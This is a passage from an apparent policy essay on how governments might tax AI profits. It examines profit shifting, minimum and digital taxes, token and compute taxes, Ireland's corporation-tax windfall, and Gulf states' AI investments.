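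Profit shifting of this kind is very common. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion of profits to tax havens in 2022, or 35 percent of what they earned outside their home countries. Foreign multinationals booked just under $300 billion in Ireland in 2025, according to *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland* (Setser and Weilandt, 2026). Some of that comes from real factories and offices. But Microsoft booked over 80 percent of its $62.5 billion foreign profit in Ireland in its 2026 fiscal year, far more than the country's share of its customers.

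Companies don't shift all the profits they could to lower-tax countries. Research that Wossnig cites suggests that reported profits fall by about 0.8 percent for each percentage point of extra tax, so a ten-point increase would reduce them by roughly 8 percent. AI developers may respond more strongly than this average because they have fewer factories and shops tying their profits to a place.

### The global minimum tax

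Since 2024 dozens of countries have applied a minimum tax of 15 percent to the largest multinationals. If a company pays less than that in a country where it books profits, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

In the example, the minimum tax halves the company's saving, from 18 to 9. But if the affiliate's country charges the top-up, that country gets all the extra money. The country where people use the AI still collects 2.5.

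A January 2026 agreement exempted American companies, which include most leading AI developers outside China, from part of the system. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), groups with an American parent no longer face the second and third rules, though they still owe domestic top-up taxes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces the exemption to a June 2025 deal in which the G7 countries accepted that American law already taxed these companies' profits adequately. If the affiliate in the example belonged to an American company and its host had no top-up tax, only the United States could now collect the missing 9, under its own rules.

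### Taxes on sales

A digital services tax falls on a company's revenue, so a license fee can't reduce it. At 3 percent, it would collect 6 on the subsidiary's sales of 200, more than twice what the profit tax collected. But companies owe it even when they lose money. Anthropic, for example, would have had to pay it in the third quarter of 2026 despite making an operating loss.

Digital services taxes have raised little so far. *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), published by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, puts the 2025 total for Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria at about $3.6 billion. *Digital Services Taxes as Actually Implemented* reports that British receipts rose from £358 million to £808 million a year between 2020 and 2025, and that five companies paid 90 percent. Even the higher figure is less than a thousandth of British tax revenue. The British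 tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so it may not apply when a business pays for access to an AI model. Companies also pass on some of the cost. Amazon passed about half of its British bill on to sellers and consumers.

The United States treats digital services taxes as an attack on its companies. Canada repealed its 3 percent tax in March 2026, after President Trump moved to cut off trade talks over it (Bloomberg Tax, *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget*, 2026). In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). He might not be able to carry out the threat, because the Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February, but governments whose countries export a lot to the United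 States may not want to take the risk.

### Taxes designed for AI

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments should tax as machines take over work. They calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50 percent of the economy when capital gets a third of income, and less than 10 percent when capital gets 90 percent.

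Their preferred replacement is a tax on consumption, while people still do most of the consuming. To raise all its current revenue this way, the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. Companies can't shift their customers' purchases to another country as easily as they can shift their own profits. But if most people lived on government payments, much of the tax they paid would just return the government's own money. The net revenue would have to come from owners' spending, and foreign owners mostly spend their money abroad.

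Korinek and Lockwood also favor taxing rents, as Norway does with oil. But rent is hard to tell from the reward for a risky investment. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion on a model, nine fail, and the tenth earns $12 billion. Its $11 billion profit looks like rent, but investors in the ten companies have together made only $2 billion. If the government took 90 percent of the winner's profit, the investors would get back $2.1 billion of the $10 billion they spent, and nobody would fund the next ten. Norway avoids this problem by sharing losses as well as profits. A government that did the same for AI, at the same 90 percent rate, would have to pay the nine failed companies $8.1 billion, and voters might object.

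A compute tax is a tax on chips or the computing they do. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid it while people are still the main consumers, because it discourages investment. One advantage is that it taxes something physical. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data centers' electricity use. Utilities already meter electricity, but they can't easily tell how much of it goes to AI, and a company can put its next data center in another state.

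A token tax falls on the pieces of text that a model processes or produces. *Position* proposes setting the tax as a percentage of the customer's bill. The government where the customer uses the AI would get the money, wherever the data center was. Cloud companies would check developers' token counts, since customers can't see how many tokens a model used.

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, as would *Position*, to avoid taxing production. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so with that exemption, a 10 percent token tax adopted by every government in the world would have raised less than $340 million from the company's $17 billion of third-quarter revenue. Ordinary sales taxes would still apply to whatever those businesses sold to consumers.

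Some American proposals would charge a fixed amount per token instead. Wossnig quotes the critic Dave Friedman, who objects that developers decide what counts as a token and could make tokens bigger. Prices per token have also fallen so fast that a fixed charge would soon be far too high, and if governments kept cutting it to match, it would raise almost nothing. A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids both problems, but it still misses people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they don't buy tokens.

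If AI systems eventually own most capital and spend the proceeds on their own projects, taxes on human consumption would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. The best rate rises to about 11 percent if the economy grows faster and people are less willing to postpone consumption. The calculation assumes that a government could still make the owners pay, which critics of AI wealth doubt.

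Many AI taxes would raise too little to change a government's relationship with its citizens. Faivre and Cen want taxes partly to pay for overseeing AI, and the American standards agency NIST received at least $55 million for AI research in 2026. A tax that raised a similar amount might make AI safer, but the government would still depend on taxpayers.

### A simulated country that imports its AI

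Wossnig tested several of these taxes on a simulated country that uses foreign AI. It has 2,000 households, some doing routine work alongside robots and others doing mental work alongside AI. Robots earn only an ordinary return, which competition gradually reduces. The foreign AI company collects a quarter of the value produced by mental work, or about 13 percent of the whole economy, as rent through a tax-deductible license fee. It uses the money to buy the country's companies.

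| Policy | Revenue from taxing capital, percent of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit tax only | 0 | 69% |
| 15 percent tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10 percent levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30 percent tax on the license fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

Moving the servers abroad made no lasting difference to these results. But when the company could shift profits by booking its fees in a low-tax country, revenue under a full set of taxes fell from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output.

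The ranking of the taxes is more believable than the figures. It held when Wossnig made the rent much smaller or larger, but the rent is an assumption, and most AI developers don't yet earn nearly that much. Ordinary profit taxes also raise more in reality than in the simulation. Microsoft, for example, paid $5.5 billion to foreign governments other than Ireland's in its 2026 fiscal year. Foreign ownership is high in the simulation because the company can buy only the country's own assets. When it instead took all its rent home as goods, its ownership share fell to zero, but the country invested less and its output fell by more than a quarter.

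### Competition leaves less to tax

Wossnig also considered a case in which rivals and open-weight models push down the price of AI. As the rent disappeared, foreign ownership fell from 69 percent toward zero, but the government had nothing left to tax. So competition and taxation can both stop a foreign company from buying up the country, but only taxation raises money.

The AI company in the earlier example earns $400 million a month above its running costs. A 25 percent tax on that surplus would raise $100 million a month. If competition cut the company's price to its running costs, the government would lose all that revenue, but customers would save $400 million a month. Some of the saving might become wages or profits at local businesses, which the government could tax.

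For countries that import AI, supporting open models also has the advantage of being less likely than a tax to provoke American tariffs. But cheaper AI wouldn't pay the rent of people who had lost their wages, so they would still need support.

### Bargaining with people who can leave

In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien tried to explain why some European monarchs shared power with parliaments. Merchants could hide their goods from the tax collector or ship them elsewhere, which landowners couldn't do with their fields. A king who wanted the merchants' money therefore had to offer them something in return, such as influence over trade or war. Bates and Lien argue that rulers generally concede more say to people whose assets are easier to move.

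A ruler with oil has little need to bargain for tax revenue. A government that wants to tax AI profits does need to bargain, but with the owners, who can move the profits, so AI wealth isn't necessarily safer for citizens. A few citizens, such as researchers whom other countries would gladly hire, would have similar leverage. People whose work no longer had any market value would not, because the government would lose no revenue if they left.

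Owners of AI companies may want only a low tax rate, not a say in government. A merchant who disliked the king's taxes had to take his goods elsewhere and lose his local customers, but an AI company can keep its customers and move only its profits.

I think mobility helps citizens mostly indirectly, by keeping the government dependent on taxes on wages and ordinary spending. That protection disappears once there are few wages left to tax.

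### The countries where AI companies are based

The United States is in a much stronger position to tax AI profits than a country that only buys AI, because it can tax the parent companies and it taxes its citizens on their income wherever they live. In Wossnig's simulation, a wealth tax works only when the owners live in the country. Setser and Weilandt note that Alphabet and Nvidia have moved their intellectual property back to the United States and pay a decent amount of tax there.

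But drug companies show that a home country can lose its tax base as well. The six largest American ones set aside nothing for expected US taxes in 2023 and 2024. Most had moved their patents and the production of key ingredients abroad, which let them report even profits on sales to Americans elsewhere. AbbVie, for example, reported losing $3.5 billion in the United States and making $10 billion in other countries. AI developers could try the same, though a government might stop them on security grounds from transferring a leading model abroad.

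Milin argues in *Why Doesn’t the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?* that higher corporate taxes wouldn't make American companies less competitive. If that is right, the main obstacle in the United States is politics, and a president with enough support in Congress could collect far more. China has even more control over its companies and restricts how much money can leave the country. So the danger of a government living on AI income is greatest in the two countries that lead in AI. Most other governments are more likely to have too little AI revenue than too much.

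### Evidence that would settle the question

If AI companies published their sales, staff, profits and taxes for each country, readers could see how much profit the companies shift between countries. American companies have recently started to give more detail in their annual reports about the taxes they pay in cash, according to The FACT Coalition's *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026). If Anthropic becomes steadily profitable, its reports should show whether it records the profits on its foreign sales in the countries where its customers are.

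The 2026 exemption also makes it possible to compare American companies with similar European ones. If only the American companies start booking more profit in countries without a top-up tax, the minimum tax had been restraining them.

Researchers could test Bates and Lien's argument by looking at what governments offer when AI companies threaten to move. Tax cuts and private meetings would benefit only the companies' owners. Stronger courts, open budgets or more power for elected legislatures would suggest that citizens can gain from a bargain they had no part in.

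## Ireland's tax windfall from a few multinationals

Ireland gains from the profit shifting that costs other governments revenue. Corporation tax, the Irish tax on company profits, rose from 4 percent of the country's tax receipts in 1984 to 31 percent in 2025, according to Brian Cronin's *Corporation tax* (2026). About three quarters of it came from American corporate groups in the year to June 2023. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an official watchdog where Cronin is an economist, has repeatedly warned the government about relying on this money.

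Ireland is therefore a good place to test whether a government becomes less accountable when it depends on a few foreign companies that could move their profits elsewhere.

### How booked profits became public revenue

Since 2003 Ireland has taxed companies' trading profits at 12.5 percent, a low rate that can still raise a lot of money for a small country. Suppose an American software company employs 1,000 people in Dublin to sell to customers across Europe. If its Irish subsidiary only handles sales, it might make a profit of €100 million and pay €12.5 million in tax. If the subsidiary also owns the rights to the software, it might make €8 billion with the same 1,000 employees and pay €1 billion in tax, or about €180 for every person in Ireland.

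For a long time Ireland collected little from such arrangements, because a company could register there but be resident for tax in a place such as Bermuda. Ireland began closing this route in 2015, under international pressure. New international standards also made it harder for companies to keep patents in countries where they had no real operations. Many companies already had staff in Ireland, so they moved their patents and software rights there. The global minimum tax should bring in more. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026) cites an estimate of €5 billion, spread over 2026 and 2027.

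In 2016 the European Commission decided that Irish tax rulings had let Apple pay almost nothing on much of its European profit, and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. The Irish government didn't want the money and went to court alongside Apple to fight the order, but they lost in September 2024. Apple's payments came to €10.9 billion in 2024 and €1.7 billion in 2025, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. The Council leaves these one-off payments out of its estimates.

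### GNI* and the size of the Irish economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts everything that companies produce in a country, including profits that belong to foreigners. Irish statisticians therefore also publish modified gross national income (GNI*). They start from gross national income, which leaves out most of the profits that foreign owners earn. They then subtract the profits of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland, as well as depreciation on intellectual property held by multinationals and on aircraft owned by leasing companies.

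Irish government debt was 32.9 percent of GDP in 2025 but 61.7 percent of GNI*, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Supporting items* (2026). GDP was therefore almost 1.9 times GNI*.

GDP and GNI* can move in opposite directions. In November 2026 the European Commission predicted that Irish GDP would shrink that year, according to The Irish Times' *State’s budget surplus will halve by 2028 as spending outpaces revenue* (2026). The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026), published in June, puts GNI* growth at 3.2 percent. Employment was at a record high, so GNI* is probably closer to what most people experienced.

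### Three groups and an €11 billion gap

Cronin estimates that three groups paid 46 percent of all corporation tax in 2024, or about €13 billion. In 2017 the top three paid 32 percent. Two of the three groups in 2024 are technology companies, which together paid almost €11 billion. The Council doesn't name them, but RTÉ's *Almost half of Corporation Tax paid by three multinationals, says fiscal watchdog* reports that the three are understood to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly. Cronin admits the estimates are crude, because the groups don't publish accounts for each Irish subsidiary.

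The top three companies' share may have fallen since. Turner (2026), in *Fiscal warning*, reports that the Council's December 2026 assessment puts it at about 43 percent for 2025. That is a drop of three points, which may mean little because the estimate is crude. The ten largest payers' share also fell slightly, from 57 to 56 percent, according to official figures reported by RTÉ. Total corporation tax rose by 17 percent to €32.9 billion, so if the Council again left out Apple's back taxes, the top three paid about €14 billion, more than the year before.

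One company's results can change these figures quickly. Another American drug company was among the top three until its profits fell sharply, and Eli Lilly probably took its place in 2023. Irish drug exports to the United States soared in 2025, largely because of one ingredient for weight-loss and diabetes medicines. Cronin found that the ingredient was going to one state, Indiana, where Eli Lilly has its headquarters.

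The Council uses the finance department's estimates to separate "excess" corporation tax from the rest. Excess receipts are those that activity in the domestic economy can't explain. The Council's June forecasts show how much the budget depends on them.

| € billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget surplus | 11.2 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Excess corporation tax | 18.4 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 26.7 |
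| Balance without the excess | –7.2 | –11.3 | –16.8 | –20.9 |
| Surplus as a share of corporation tax | 34% | 25% | 15% | 13% |

Without the excess, Ireland would have a deficit of about 3 percent of GNI* in 2026, despite unemployment of only 5 percent. The December assessment gives nearly the same figure, almost €11 billion. These forecasts change, however, and the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2025) had put the 2026 gap at about €14 billion.

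### Signs of a rentier state

The excess receipts are much like the foreign rents in Mahdavy's definition of a rentier state, and very few people help to earn them. The ten largest payers of corporation tax provide about 39,000 jobs, according to *More than corporation tax* (Cronin, 2026). That is less than 1 percent of the 4.4 million jobs counted in the Revenue Commissioners' *Headline Results 2025*, and a smaller share than oil provided in the Arab states of the 1980s. The ten companies paid roughly €18 billion in corporation tax in 2025, or more than €450,000 for each job they provide.

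The government has also been spending the money quickly. The Council calculates that public spending, after allowing for changes in tax policy, grew by 9 percent in 2025, against an official limit of 5.1 percent. The government plans faster spending growth to 2028 than any other country in the European Union. Turner reports that government employment has risen 50 percent since 2014, compared with a typical rise of 9 percent across the OECD. This looks a little like the Gulf states' practice of handing out government jobs, but Ireland had cut its public workforce after the financial crisis, so 2014 was a low starting point.

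Simon Harris, the finance minister, defended the 2026 budget partly by pointing to the need for infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025). Ireland does need more housing, water and power lines. But the Council finds that almost 80 percent of the planned increase in spending up to 2030 is for day-to-day costs, which the government will still have to pay if the companies leave.

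In 2024 the government created two savings funds for its risky tax receipts: the Future Ireland Fund, mainly for the costs of an aging population, and the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund. In June the Council calculated that the government would save only about one euro in six of corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. In December it put the share at one in ten for 2028 to 2030 alone, about the same as in the June forecasts for those years.

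According to Turner, the government plans to transfer €71 billion into its funds between 2026 and 2030, but its surpluses will total just under €28 billion. From 2027 it will have to borrow some of the money it puts in. This borrowing will add to the state's assets as well as its debts, because the state will own the funds' investments. The Council expects the state's assets to equal most of its debts by 2030, but still wants the government to pay into the funds out of larger surpluses.

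Excluding the windfall from multinationals, Ireland's government revenue has fallen to a share of national income that is low by Irish standards, mainly because consumption taxes bring in relatively less. Rulers of oil states have similarly let other taxes decline, though much further.

It is harder to tell how much the companies influence policy. The Apple case suggests they have some influence, since Ireland went to court to avoid receiving €13 billion from the company. In 2021 Ireland also held out against the global minimum tax until negotiators changed "at least 15 percent" to "15 percent". MacInnes (2026) argues in *Ireland's dangerous dependency culture* that anxiety about losing multinationals now affects how Ireland builds infrastructure. In an opinion column, The Irish Times (2026) complains that voters want the services this money buys but won't admit to the compromises involved.

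The companies don't always get what they want. Until late 2025 there was an effective moratorium on new data centers around Dublin, even though two technology companies were Ireland's biggest taxpayers. Data centers used 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. If the government did whatever its largest taxpayers wanted, it would probably have secured enough electricity for new data centers.

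In 2013, the campaigners Nicholas Shaxson and John Christensen compared tax havens with oil states. They argued that places such as Jersey suffer from a "finance curse", in which a large financial industry crowds out other businesses and lawmakers come to serve it. Ireland is similarly tempted to protect an industry that could move abroad, but its economy is much larger and more varied.

### Why Irish governments still need their citizens

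Ireland doesn't meet Beblawi's stricter definition of a rentier state, because rents neither dominate its economy nor go mainly to the government. The excess receipts equal about 5.5 percent of GNI* and only about 13 percent of government revenue, and the companies keep most of their profits. Even corporation tax as a whole makes up about the same share of Ireland's tax revenue as oil does of Norway's state revenue.

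Work still pays for much more of the Irish state than company profits do.

| Receipts in 2025 | € billion |
|---|---|
| Income tax | 36.6 |
| Corporation tax, including Apple's back taxes | 34.7 |
| Value-added tax on purchases | 22.9 |
| Social insurance contributions | 19.5 |

Income tax and social insurance together raised €56 billion, most of it from people's earnings. A government that let its schools decay would eventually lose some of that money. The best-paid fifth of employees paid 76 percent of the income tax collected through payrolls, but everyone who buys things pays value-added tax.

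Multinationals also contribute through their workers. US companies directly employ around 220,000 people in Ireland, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council. Cronin calculates that in 2024 foreign-owned multinationals in manufacturing, technology and finance paid over €19 billion in corporation tax and another €13 billion in payroll taxes and value-added tax. These companies provided about a tenth of the country's jobs. He thinks the €13 billion is safer than the corporation tax, because a factory is harder to move than a patent.

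These jobs also make it harder to tell how much of the companies' influence comes from the tax they pay. Irish ministers may defend the companies' interests because they need the tax, but also because the companies' employees can vote.

Irish voters can remove a government that wastes a windfall, as they did in 2011. In the 2000s the state came to rely on taxes from a property boom. When the boom collapsed, Fianna Fáil, the main governing party, had to cut spending and raise other taxes. The party lost nearly three quarters of its seats at the next election.

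Competitive elections may explain some of the spending. An Irish politician who wants to save the windfall has to compete with others who promise a new hospital wing or a tax cut. Irish governments and Gulf rulers might both save too little, but Irish governments spend partly because voters can replace them, while a Gulf ruler spends to keep citizens quiet. Ireland's rapid spending is the strongest evidence for calling it a rentier state, but we can learn little from it about whether the government has become less accountable.

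### What Ireland can show about AI

Ireland's experience suggests that an established democracy can for years depend heavily on a few companies that could move elsewhere without its citizens losing their political power. But Ireland has had record employment throughout the windfall, so its experience can't show what would happen if citizens' work lost its value, which is the most important part of Drago and Laine's argument.

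Ireland's tax revenue is also exposed to AI because its two largest taxpayers are technology companies, and the biggest technology companies are spending heavily on AI. Cronin warns that future Irish tax receipts are very uncertain because it is unclear whether these companies will earn the profits they hope for. In September 2026 the Economic and Social Research Institute, a Dublin research body, expected AI investment in Ireland to continue in the near term but urged the government to gradually end its reliance on the windfall (Brennan, 2026, *We need to be 'weaning ourselves off' corporation tax windfall*).

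If corporation tax receipts fell back to their 2020 level of €11.8 billion, Ireland's budget deficit would reach nearly €30 billion by 2030, according to a government estimate reported in Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink* (2025). The government would then have to raise citizens' taxes sharply or cut their services. If taxation creates accountability, citizens would probably start watching ministers more closely.

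AI could also succeed and replace some of the well-paid staff. Cronin describes a typical large technology company with 6,500 Irish workers, who each earn about €160,000 and bring in about €80,000 in payroll taxes. If AI replaced half of them, the government would lose €260 million a year, while the company would save about €570 million in pay and social insurance. Even if the AI cost nothing and all the savings became Irish profit, a 15 percent tax would recover only about €85 million.

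The government would therefore be €175 million worse off, which gives it a reason to want those people in work. But Ireland's two largest corporation taxpayers paid an average of about €5.5 billion each in 2024. If AI raised such a company's Irish profits by just over 3 percent, the extra tax would cover the loss. The Irish government already has much more at stake in its largest corporate taxpayers' profits than in the jobs they provide.

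If Ireland lost all its revenue from income tax and social insurance, corporation tax revenue would have to rise to about 2.6 times its 2025 level to replace it, before the government spent anything on supporting people who had lost their jobs.

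## Gulf states turning oil money into AI infrastructure

Several Gulf monarchies are using oil and gas money to buy shares in AI companies and build data centers. This makes the state an owner of the source of the income, much as it is with oil, whereas Ireland taxes profits that belong to foreign companies. The Gulf investments could show whether a rentier state can survive after oil without coming to need its citizens' work or taxes.

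### From oil exports to AI shares

The oil money passes through state investment funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), for instance, owns about 16 percent of Saudi Aramco, the national oil company. Aramco planned to pay roughly $85 billion in dividends in 2025, which would give the PIF almost $14 billion. The PIF owns all of Humain, an AI company launched that year, and Aramco is due to take a stake, according to EnterpriseAM. The PIF also borrows and has other businesses, so not all the money it puts into AI comes from oil.

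Most of the oil in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belongs to Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates. Abu Dhabi began planning a dedicated AI investor in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). That investor, MGX, started in 2024 with backing from the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so it is hard to separate the state from the ruling family's business.

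By July 2026 MGX had raised $49 billion for its first fund and held stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Quartz (2026) reported. Some of that money came from investors in North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National (2026), and they will share any profits. Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. That December, Qai, an AI company the fund owns, announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield.

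Foreign investments have already helped one Gulf ruler get by without oil. In the late 1980s, Kuwait earned more from its investments abroad than from selling oil. The emir had closed the elected parliament in 1986, and the change in income did not lead him to reopen it. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, the exiled government lived on the investments. That October the ruling family, which did not need Kuwaitis' taxes, promised to restore parliament because it needed their political support against the occupation.

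AI shares would provide a less dependable income than Kuwait's, which came from many industries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is steadily profitable yet, so a shareholder who wants cash has to sell shares. Foreign governments can also freeze shares held abroad, much as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

### Announced plans and running computers

The Saudi company Humain plans to have data centers that can draw 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of electricity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). In early 2026, all of Saudi Arabia's data centers combined could draw only 0.467 GW.

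The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 0.44 GW for 2025, so the country seems to have added about 0.027 GW in a quarter. At that pace, it would take 13 years to reach 1.9 GW. The pace could jump because large sites open all at once, but most of Humain's capacity is still only planned.

Some of the money is also only planned. In January 2026 a Saudi state fund signed a non-binding agreement to provide up to $1.2 billion for 0.25 GW of Humain's data centers (Arab News (2026), in *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure*). That is at most $4.8 million per megawatt, compared with about $30 million expected for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The Saudi figure presumably excludes most of the cost of the chips. In August Humain announced plans with the American company Together AI to build another 0.25 GW data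 center (Gad (2026), in *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom*).

Humain is looking for outside money while the Saudi government cuts spending. It hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Amazon has promised up to 0.05 GW of capacity in the kingdom's first AI zone by 2028, which is small compared with Humain's targets.

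### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the Gulf's largest AI project, a planned 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. Under the plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would help run it. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would be allowed to use the computers.

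G42 is building the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, with partners including Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco (TradeArabia's *G42 welcomes US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). In September 2026 Khazna, the G42-backed company responsible for the buildings, still expected to open the first 0.2 GW by the end of the year.

At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Abu Dhabi has plenty of energy, but cheap electricity saves little compared with the cost of buildings and chips. If electricity there cost 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than in Virginia, a gigawatt of data centers running all year would save about $260 million. Replacing the $30 billion of buildings and chips every five years would cost $6 billion a year, so the saving would be only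 about 4 percent of that. Abu Dhabi could charge much more for its sites if companies couldn't get enough power elsewhere at a reasonable price.

### Chips that need Washington's permission

Abu Dhabi owns its oil, but it needs American permission to import the best AI chips. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers. It has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

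G42 has also made concessions. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. By February 2026, G42 was building a system that would let American officials check who was using its computers.

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip export rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who can now receive advanced chips there without a license: Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Other state-owned companies still need approval. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), even approved buyers need a license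 in some cases, such as when they know the chips will train AI for Chinese military intelligence.

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies or apply again. TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. No oil ruler since the nationalizations of the 1970s has had to consider selling control of the national oil company to keep receiving equipment.

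The Emiratis have leverage too, because AI companies need their money. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing investing in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

Some American politicians suspect that Emirati money has also bought political favors. TNW reports that Democrats in Congress pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of a Trump family cryptocurrency business months before the chip approvals. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the implication, and no investigation has found wrongdoing.

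### The Iranian attacks and the new plan

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, which lies near an air base that American troops use. Satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had targeted them.

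The UAE is revising its plans, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed people. The first gigawatt should go ahead near the air base with more protection, but the government will probably spread the other four around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites, and may put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. Reuters couldn't establish how close the plan was to final or how much it would add to the cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

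Dispersing the data centers should make them harder to destroy, but it won't spread political control, because one company would still run them and the government would still control the power lines. The ruler could hold 20 sites about as easily as one, so in practice they would still be a point-source resource.

The attacks also showed that buyers depend less on the Gulf for computing than for oil. In 2019 drones and missiles knocked out about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production, and the world price jumped by roughly 15 percent because nobody could quickly replace so much oil. When a Gulf data center goes down, its customers can often move their work to another country. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor quoted in Al-Eqtisadiah, expects Western cloud companies to hedge by shifting some of their network elsewhere. He thinks that without long-term commitments from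 these companies, the Gulf's giant projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers.

### More rent, or more dependence

Leaving aside how much money is involved, several of the properties that make oil politically useful to rulers carry over to AI.

| Property of oil | Shares in foreign AI companies | Data centers at home |
|---|---|---|
| The state owns it | Yes, but only a minority stake | Largely, through companies such as G42 and Humain |
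| Few citizens work in it | Yes | Yes, once construction ends |
| The buyers are foreign | Mostly | Mostly, though local ministries and businesses will use some |
| It can't move abroad | It is already abroad | The buildings can't, but the customers can |
| The income lasts | Only if the companies keep ahead of rivals | Only with new chips every few years |
| The ruler controls the key input | No | No, since chips and leading models come from abroad |

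On one reading, AI extends the rentier state beyond oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible new export for the UAE (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). If foreign customers paid enough for them, the government could keep taxes low and hand out jobs even after the oil ran out. Kuwait's experience supports this reading, because it showed that a ruler with no oil to sell could still live on foreign income.

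The Gulf states may instead be replacing a resource they own with a business that depends on the US government and a handful of companies. An American president could stop the supply of chips, and OpenAI could take its work elsewhere. A government that knew this might want to keep a broader set of taxpayers in case the AI income failed.

The license terms better support the second reading as a description of the business, but dependence on Washington wouldn't necessarily help Emiratis. The American conditions concern China and chip security, and none requires elections or a free press. The July rule even makes it easier for the UAE government to import some goods that the United States restricts for crime-control reasons, a category that includes police equipment.

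AI may also give Washington another reason to protect Gulf rulers. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) argues that the United States no longer values the region only for its oil, shipping lanes and military bases. A ruler with a strong foreign protector has less to fear from citizens, whether or not the data centers make money.

For now, AI adds to oil income rather than replacing it. If Washington cut off new chips in 2027, Abu Dhabi would lose a promising business but would still have its oil. Dependence on American chips would matter much more in 20 or 30 years if AI had become the main source of revenue.

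### Jobs, taxes and political rights

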